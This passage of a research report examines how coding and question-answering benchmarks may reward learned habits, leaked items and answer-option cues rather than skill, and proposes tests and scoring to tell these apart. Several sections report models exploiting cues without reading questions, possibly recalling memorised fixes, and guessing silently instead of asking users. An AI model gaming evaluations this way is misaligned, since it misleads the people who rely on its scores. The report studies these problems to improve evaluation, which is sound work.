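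Kimi stayed about level because in most runs it submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could raise anything else, and not because it coped well with criticism.

The larger fall for Opus and GPT 5.5 came when they moved from full instructions to the mild user. The mild user reveals a lot, so vague requests probably don't explain most of that fall. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, while misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of requirements over a long job.

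### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user can be accurate without being realistic. People who checked 120 conversations from Dialogue-SWEBench found that the simulated user stayed faithful to the issue, kept to the goal and respected its limits in 97.5% of them. The check didn't measure whether real users would answer as patiently or as clearly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

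Simulated users can also withhold too much information. About 12% of the failure labels in SWE-INTERACT were for requirements that the user never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests called a function without a list of allowed websites, which worked only if the function had a built-in default, but the simulated user hadn't said that the list should be optional.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates the effect of questions without simulating the answers. If a model asks for something it needs, the benchmark replaces that run's result with the model's average result on the same task when given full instructions. This avoids the quirks of a simulated user but gives a poor question as much credit as a good one.

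All these methods rely on the full issue containing the answer. A real shop owner might not have decided what to do about missing phone numbers, and might need the engineer to explain the options. The studies are also mainly about missing information, so they don't establish how models handle contradictory requests or false diagnoses.

### How engineers compare

Ambig-SWE, Dialogue-SWEBench and SWE-INTERACT tested only models, and there seems to be no comparable direct measurement of engineers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that human developers ask when information is missing, but the works they cite are about clarification in dialogue, not about engineers attempting the same tasks. Edwards and Schuster also say that developers naturally ask.

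The closest comparison with humans comes from conversation in general. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites research on conversation logs that found humans were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. This supports the idea that models ask too little, but asking more often doesn't necessarily mean asking at the right time, and the finding doesn't show how many coding tasks an engineer would solve.

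Engineers would fail some of the underspecified tasks if they couldn't ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues define a task as underspecified when the missing information would prevent even an expert from solving it. If their summaries all met that definition, an expert would fail every task in the Hidden condition, and a model's failures there wouldn't be evidence of learned habits. Its successes would be more suspicious. Qwen 3 Coder correctly guessed what was wrong with Django's handling of two-digit years. It cited internet standards from memory and explored little of the code. The guess could reflect good engineering knowledge, or the model could have seen the fix.

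### Other reasons for a model to fail

If a model silently leaves the courier's phone column blank, it may be following a habit of benchmark authors. It may also have failed to think of the alternatives, thought of them but not asked, or had no one to ask.

Models differ a great deal in how much they infer from a request. One SWE-INTERACT task asks for changes to how a library catalogue matches imported authors with its existing records. From the same casual request, GPT 5.5 wrote a plan that covered 96% of the requirements by weight, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan covered 19%. Gemini's plan missed several details about merging records and handling conflicts. This looks like weak inference, but the task comes from a public project, so GPT 5.5 may have remembered some of the answer.

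A model can also recognise that a request is unclear and still not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often identified an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly gave direct answers when asked to respond to it. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models could request clarification for a small penalty. Their confidence ratings showed that they could detect an unreliable speaker, but they didn't use this to decide when to ask, and some asked too often while others guessed.

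King and Flanigan cite an analysis of SWE-chat which found that agents asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time, while users corrected or rejected their work 44% of the time. Some of those corrections would have been for mistakes that clarification could not have prevented.

The test format can hide a model's willingness to ask questions. RealSWE's rules don't allow them, so a model that would have asked a user about the phone column has to guess, as an engineer would under the same rules. Even when a test allows questions, its prompt may make it easier to decide whether to ask than it would be at work. *LHAW* (2026), for example, tells agents that the task may be missing critical information and that they can ask for it.

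A model's reluctance to ask clarifying questions could come from training on benchmark-like tasks. Many coding environments have no user to ask, so a model trained in them gains nothing by asking and might learn to treat every request as complete. The model would have learned this habit from the benchmark format, even if it knew nothing about what particular authors prefer.

Qwen 3 Coder is the best candidate for a model that has learned a benchmark's habits. It asked no questions under any of the three prompts in Ambig-SWE's detection test, and the researchers had to add a compulsory question stage to make it interact in their main experiment. Even after learning which files to change, it often searched the code for them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe this as following a set procedure for SWE-bench-style tasks. But their prompt also suggested exploring the code after asking questions,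 so some of the repeated searching may have come from following that suggestion. The lack of questions is harder to explain that way, since all three detection prompts invited them.

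## How to tell learned habits from capability

Qwen 3 Coder may have asked no questions because it learned from tasks with nobody to ask, or because it didn't detect what was missing. Many benchmark results are ambiguous in this way, because a learned habit, a leaked item, a harder question and a lack of skill can all move a score in the same direction. Five tests can narrow down the cause: hiding part of each item, having different people write the training and test items, commissioning new items, rewriting tasks in pairs, and giving engineers the same task versions as the model.

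### Hiding part of the item

A partial-input test detects cues in the input the model can still see. Prompting a model shows which cues it can already use, but training it on the benchmark may reveal more. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend that designers do this before they release a benchmark. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model only the text of questions about images and videos. They split each test set into parts and tested the model on each part after training it only on the others.

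| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench (multiple-choice questions) | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The scores are the average probability that the model gave to the right option. Before training, VSI-Bench and MMStar looked about equally hard to guess, but VSI-Bench contained many more cues that a model could learn. Such cues can be simple. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

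Knowledge can also produce a high score. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures, but training barely changed the small model's score on those questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly used what it already knew.

A low score from a model that sees only one part of each item can hide cues that depend on both parts, such as the words shared between SNLI's premises and hypotheses. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained a model on SNLI's hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding only the last noun of each premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the items it had failed. For example, given only the noun "camera" from the premise, it correctly marked "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. In similar training examples, the child in the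 caption was smiling at a camera.

According to *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, a high score when a model is given only part of each item is only a warning sign, because the model may not use the same cues when given the whole item.

A coding version of the test could show a model the bug report without the project's code and ask which file needs changing. A correct answer might come from a habit, such as always choosing the last file in the error trace, or from information about the project in the model's training data.

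### Changing the writers

An author-disjoint split detects habits that differ between writers, but not habits they share. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) describes ten such splits of TVQA, a benchmark of questions about television clips. For each split, the researchers trained a model on questions by nine writers and tested it on a tenth writer's. In nine of the ten splits, the model scored lower than it did when the same writers had contributed to both the training and test sets.

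The tenth writer's questions may simply be harder, or cover different topics. Moving a few of them into the training set, as Geva and colleagues did, helps to rule out difficulty as the explanation.

Outsiders can't retrain most current models or find out whose writing they were trained on. But they could put solved examples in the prompt, sometimes written by the test item's writer and sometimes by someone else. If the writer's own examples help more, the model has probably learned something about how that person writes questions. The examples should cover different topics from the test item so that they don't also teach its content.

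The third test is to commission new items from new writers. A fall on the new items could mean that the old ones had leaked, so it helps to have a third set, by the original writers, that nobody has published. If people find all three sets equally hard, the pattern of scores points to an explanation:

| Published items, original writers | Unpublished items, original writers | Items by new writers | Likely explanation |
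| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | Low | Leaked items |
| High | High | Low | Habits of the original writers |
| High | High | High | Skill, or habits that both groups share |

To expose learned habits, the people writing new items should work from a description of the skill and never see the old items, unlike GSM1k's writers, who imitated GSM8K's style. However, they may end up testing a slightly different skill. Also, old and new items that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

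### One task in three versions

Paired rewrites avoid most of the trouble with difficulty because the task and the scoring stay the same. They need at least three versions to separate wording from information: the original text, a reworded text that keeps every fact, and a sparse text in the same new style. Here are some invented results, as percentages of tasks solved:

| | Original | Reworded but complete | Sparse | Points lost to wording | Points lost to missing information |
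| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 60 | 58 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Model Y | 60 | 50 | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Engineers | 75 | 75 | 70 | 0 | 5 |

The models tie on the original benchmark but have different weaknesses. Y has trouble with unfamiliar wording, so its users might get better results if another program first rewrote their requests as formal reports. That would help X little, because X needs to get the missing facts from the code or the user.

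A model's loss counts against it only to the extent that it exceeds the engineers' loss. The engineers lose 5 points when information is missing, so X's excess loss there is 3 points and Y's is zero. They lose nothing to the new wording, so X's full loss of 2 points and Y's full loss of 10 count. In total, X loses 5 points more than the engineers and Y loses 10 more.

This result depends on the measure. When information is missing, engineers can no longer solve 7% of the tasks they could solve before, compared with 10% for Y and 14% for X. By that measure, Y also copes worse with missing information than the engineers do. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

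If the rewording had accidentally removed an important fact, the engineers would probably have lost points too. Even so, Y's lower score doesn't prove that it learned the authors' phrases, since it may just be bad at reading casual English. A fourth version, as formal as the original but in different words, would help separate these explanations. If Y also did badly on it, casual language alone would not explain the result.

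Rewriting tasks but keeping the hidden tests unchanged, as in RealSWE, can miss habits in how a benchmark is graded. To expose a preference for empty lists, researchers could write one version of a task that asks for an empty list and another that asks for an error message, each with matching tests. A model that returns an empty list both times is following the habit even when instructed otherwise. A model that passes both might still fall back on the habit when the request doesn't specify what to return.

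A comparison between engineers and models should give each engineer only one version of each task, because someone who has read the complete version can't forget it before attempting the sparse one. At two hours per attempt, engineers would need about 2,300 hours to attempt all three versions of the 381 tasks once.

The result also depends on which engineers are chosen. When a request omits a project's conventions, newcomers will lose more than the project's own maintainers, who already know them, and so will make the model look better by comparison. The subtraction can't identify tests that demand something nobody could guess, because engineers will fail them in every version. Someone has to read the engineers' failed attempts to find those tests.

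### How many tasks the comparison needs

To measure the effect of a rewrite, take the difference in a model's result on each task. It is 1 if the model solved only the original, −1 if it solved only the rewrite, and 0 if the result was the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average difference:

```
standard error = sqrt( variance of the differences / number of tasks )
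```

Suppose 15% of outcomes change, in roughly equal numbers in each direction. The variance is then about 0.15. With one run of each version on 381 tasks, the number in RealSWE, the 95% interval is

```
± 1.96 × sqrt( 0.15 / 381 ) = ± 0.039, or about 3.9 percentage points
```

Model X's 2-point loss to wording would therefore have an interval from a 1.9-point gain to a 5.9-point loss. The loss isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that wording has no effect on X. The interval for Y's 10-point loss excludes zero by a wide margin. Comparing the two average scores without pairing the tasks would widen the interval to about ±7 points.

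Comparing a model's loss with the engineers' adds more uncertainty. If the engineers' outcomes change as often as the model's, and independently of them, the interval for the difference between the two losses is about ±5.5 points. X loses 3 points more than the engineers when information is missing, and that difference could easily be chance.

RealSWE's results on casual wording have the same limitation. For bug fixes, Kim and colleagues report intervals from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 1.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from a loss of 5.2 to a gain of 2.5 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so either model could be losing several points.

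Miller divides the uncertainty in a score into a part from which questions the benchmark happens to contain and a part from variation in the model's answers. Running each version several times reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, a second run cuts the variance of a score by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by at most two-thirds.

Researchers can estimate the model's own variation by running the original text twice and counting how many outcomes change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. It also sets equivalence bounds in advance to define the largest difference that counts as negligible. If researchers decide that a wording effect of less than 3 points doesn't matter, they can claim that a model has no meaningful weakness only if the whole interval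 lies between −3 and +3. An interval of ±3.9 can't meet that standard even if the measured loss is zero.

Working out the number of tasks beforehand is better. *evalci* (2026) presents software that estimates how many tasks a comparison needs to detect a given difference 80% of the time. If 15% of outcomes change in a paired comparison, a standard calculation shows that detecting a 2-point loss would require about 2,900 tasks. With 381 tasks, the loss would have to be about 5.6 points to be detected as often.

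These figures assume that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same project. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard errors on one reading benchmark. Kim and colleagues' intervals do account for tasks that come from the same project.

### More authors and private items

Benchmark builders can reduce the effect of individual writers' habits by hiring more writers and limiting how many items each one contributes. They should also vary the instructions and sample items they give writers, or the new writers will settle on the same patterns. A larger group needs more training and checking, and the quality of its items will probably be more uneven.

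Replacing the writers for each new edition makes it harder for a model to benefit from habits it learned from earlier editions. It also makes scores from different editions harder to compare, because the new writers may set harder tasks. The builders can keep some old items in each edition as a common reference, but those items are the most likely to have leaked.

Keeping items private protects against leaks. Balepur and colleagues used their BenchMarker software to search for sampled TruthfulQA items and found copies of 47% of them online. But models can still learn the writers' habits from their published work. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from running most of the tests above. Kim and colleagues make this complaint about CursorBench, a private benchmark of real coding requests. Developers could publish a random sample of a private benchmark's items, or release each set when they retire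 it.

### Checking items with BenchMarker

BenchMarker uses language models to flag three kinds of flaw: items that appear online, shortcuts in the answer options, and violations of 19 rules educators use for writing questions. It doesn't count an item as having a shortcut if the models can infer its question. This rule makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, where models picked the right option without the question for 83% of items, but BenchMarker flagged only 6% as having shortcuts.

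Balepur and colleagues compared the software's judgments with human labels. The best method for finding online copies matched the labels 71% of the time. It was usually right when it flagged an item, but it missed many copies that people had found with ordinary search engines. For the writing rules, the best single model matched 82% of the labels, but calling every item sound would have matched 74%. The flags are therefore more useful for choosing which items to inspect than for deleting items automatically.

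The researchers then checked up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks and tested ten models on them. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. Removing items that broke two or more writing rules moved some models by up to two places, more than removing items at random did. This is some reason to worry more about confusing questions than about giveaway options on these benchmarks. However, a ranking of ten models, some with scores far apart, would not reveal a gain of a point or two from shortcuts.

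Repairing an item can introduce a new flaw. BenchMarker flagged more than one correct answer in 22% of MMLU-Pro's items, up from 10% in MMLU, because some of the added options are also right. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the accepted answer is "zero". An added option, "does not change", means the same but is marked wrong.

Models didn't repair flawed items reliably either. Balepur and colleagues gave three models flawed TruthfulQA items along with a list of the errors in each. Only 26% to 32% of the rewritten items were free of writing errors, and 56% to 68% had a new error.

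### Filtering out items that models can guess

Another remedy is to remove every item that a model can answer from cues. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each item's options eight times, in random order and without the question. The model picked the right option 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, whereas random guessing would achieve this on fewer than one item on average.

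Ovcharov dropped the items that Haiku got right at least five times, leaving 8,128. Haiku's score on these fell to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Other models then attempted the remaining items, again without the questions. Since a model can score above 25% by favouring a letter that is often correct, Ovcharov also calculated what each model would have scored from its letter preferences alone.

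| | Score without the question | Expected from letter preferences | Difference, calculated before rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 points |

Llama answered "A" on 92% of items, and "A" was correct on 29% of them, so its score doesn't reflect the content of the options. GPT-5.6 didn't favor "A" and still got more than half of the items right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well in a later run, with a difference of 24 points. Filtering against Haiku clearly didn't make the test resistant to stronger models.

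The Haiku filter partly worked. Eleven of the twelve other models in the main comparison scored between 51.8% and 78.9% on a sample of the items it removed, so the filter had removed items that most models could guess. But it missed many that only stronger models could guess. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller benchmark. Even that might not protect against a later model.

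GPT-5.6 may not have been using the examiners' habits. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", the wording of Ukraine's civil code, and a wrong option changes "minor" to "various". Someone who knows the code could spot the right phrase without seeing the question. If GPT-5.6 was doing this, a stricter filter would also remove items that measure legal knowledge. Ovcharov did not test lawyers on the options alone, which would have helped to settle this, but checked for memorised items and found no evidence that they explained the scores.

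Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers from other questions, so that every option was real law, but this didn't work well either. With the question hidden, the change lowered Sonnet 4.6's score from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is far below chance, so the options still contain a cue, which a model could exploit by avoiding whatever looks right.

The format of the options mattered more. Some Swiss law exam questions have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these when they saw the options without the question. Such options give a model nothing to recognise, though examiners can still have habits in how they write the statements.

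Filtering out guessable questions can also remove a large part of a benchmark. Brown and colleagues wrote rules that removed 54% of the items in VSI-Bench. Before and after filtering, they tested a model that had trained on similar questions. Its score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the video now added 16.7 points, up from 12.4. Removing the same number of items at random left the difference at 12.4, which shows that the rules had removed mainly questions the model could answer without the video.

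The rules changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the remaining questions as a separate benchmark, not as a replacement for the original.

### Scoring reasonable assumptions

So far, researchers have tried to remove cues or stop models from learning them. Benchmark builders could also leave gaps in a task on purpose and accept any sensible way of filling them. This would measure a skill that users need, and a model would gain less by guessing one author's preference.

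For the request to fix the courier export, the benchmark's builders could have ten engineers attempt the fix, then write tests that accept each sensible way of handling a missing phone number and reject clearly bad ones, such as filling the column with zeros. They could give an extra point to a model that tells the user which choice it made.

Where the engineers disagree, the tests could also reward the model for asking for clarification. The required behaviour would then be based on what a group of competent people did rather than on one accepted fix.

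This takes far more work than reusing a project's existing tests. The builders have to pay several engineers per task, write tests for several solutions and judge answers that none of the engineers thought of. Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper, but other models could then learn its preferences. The scoring could also teach a bad habit. If a note about assumptions always earns a point, models trained on such tasks may add such a note to every answer, even when the request was clear.
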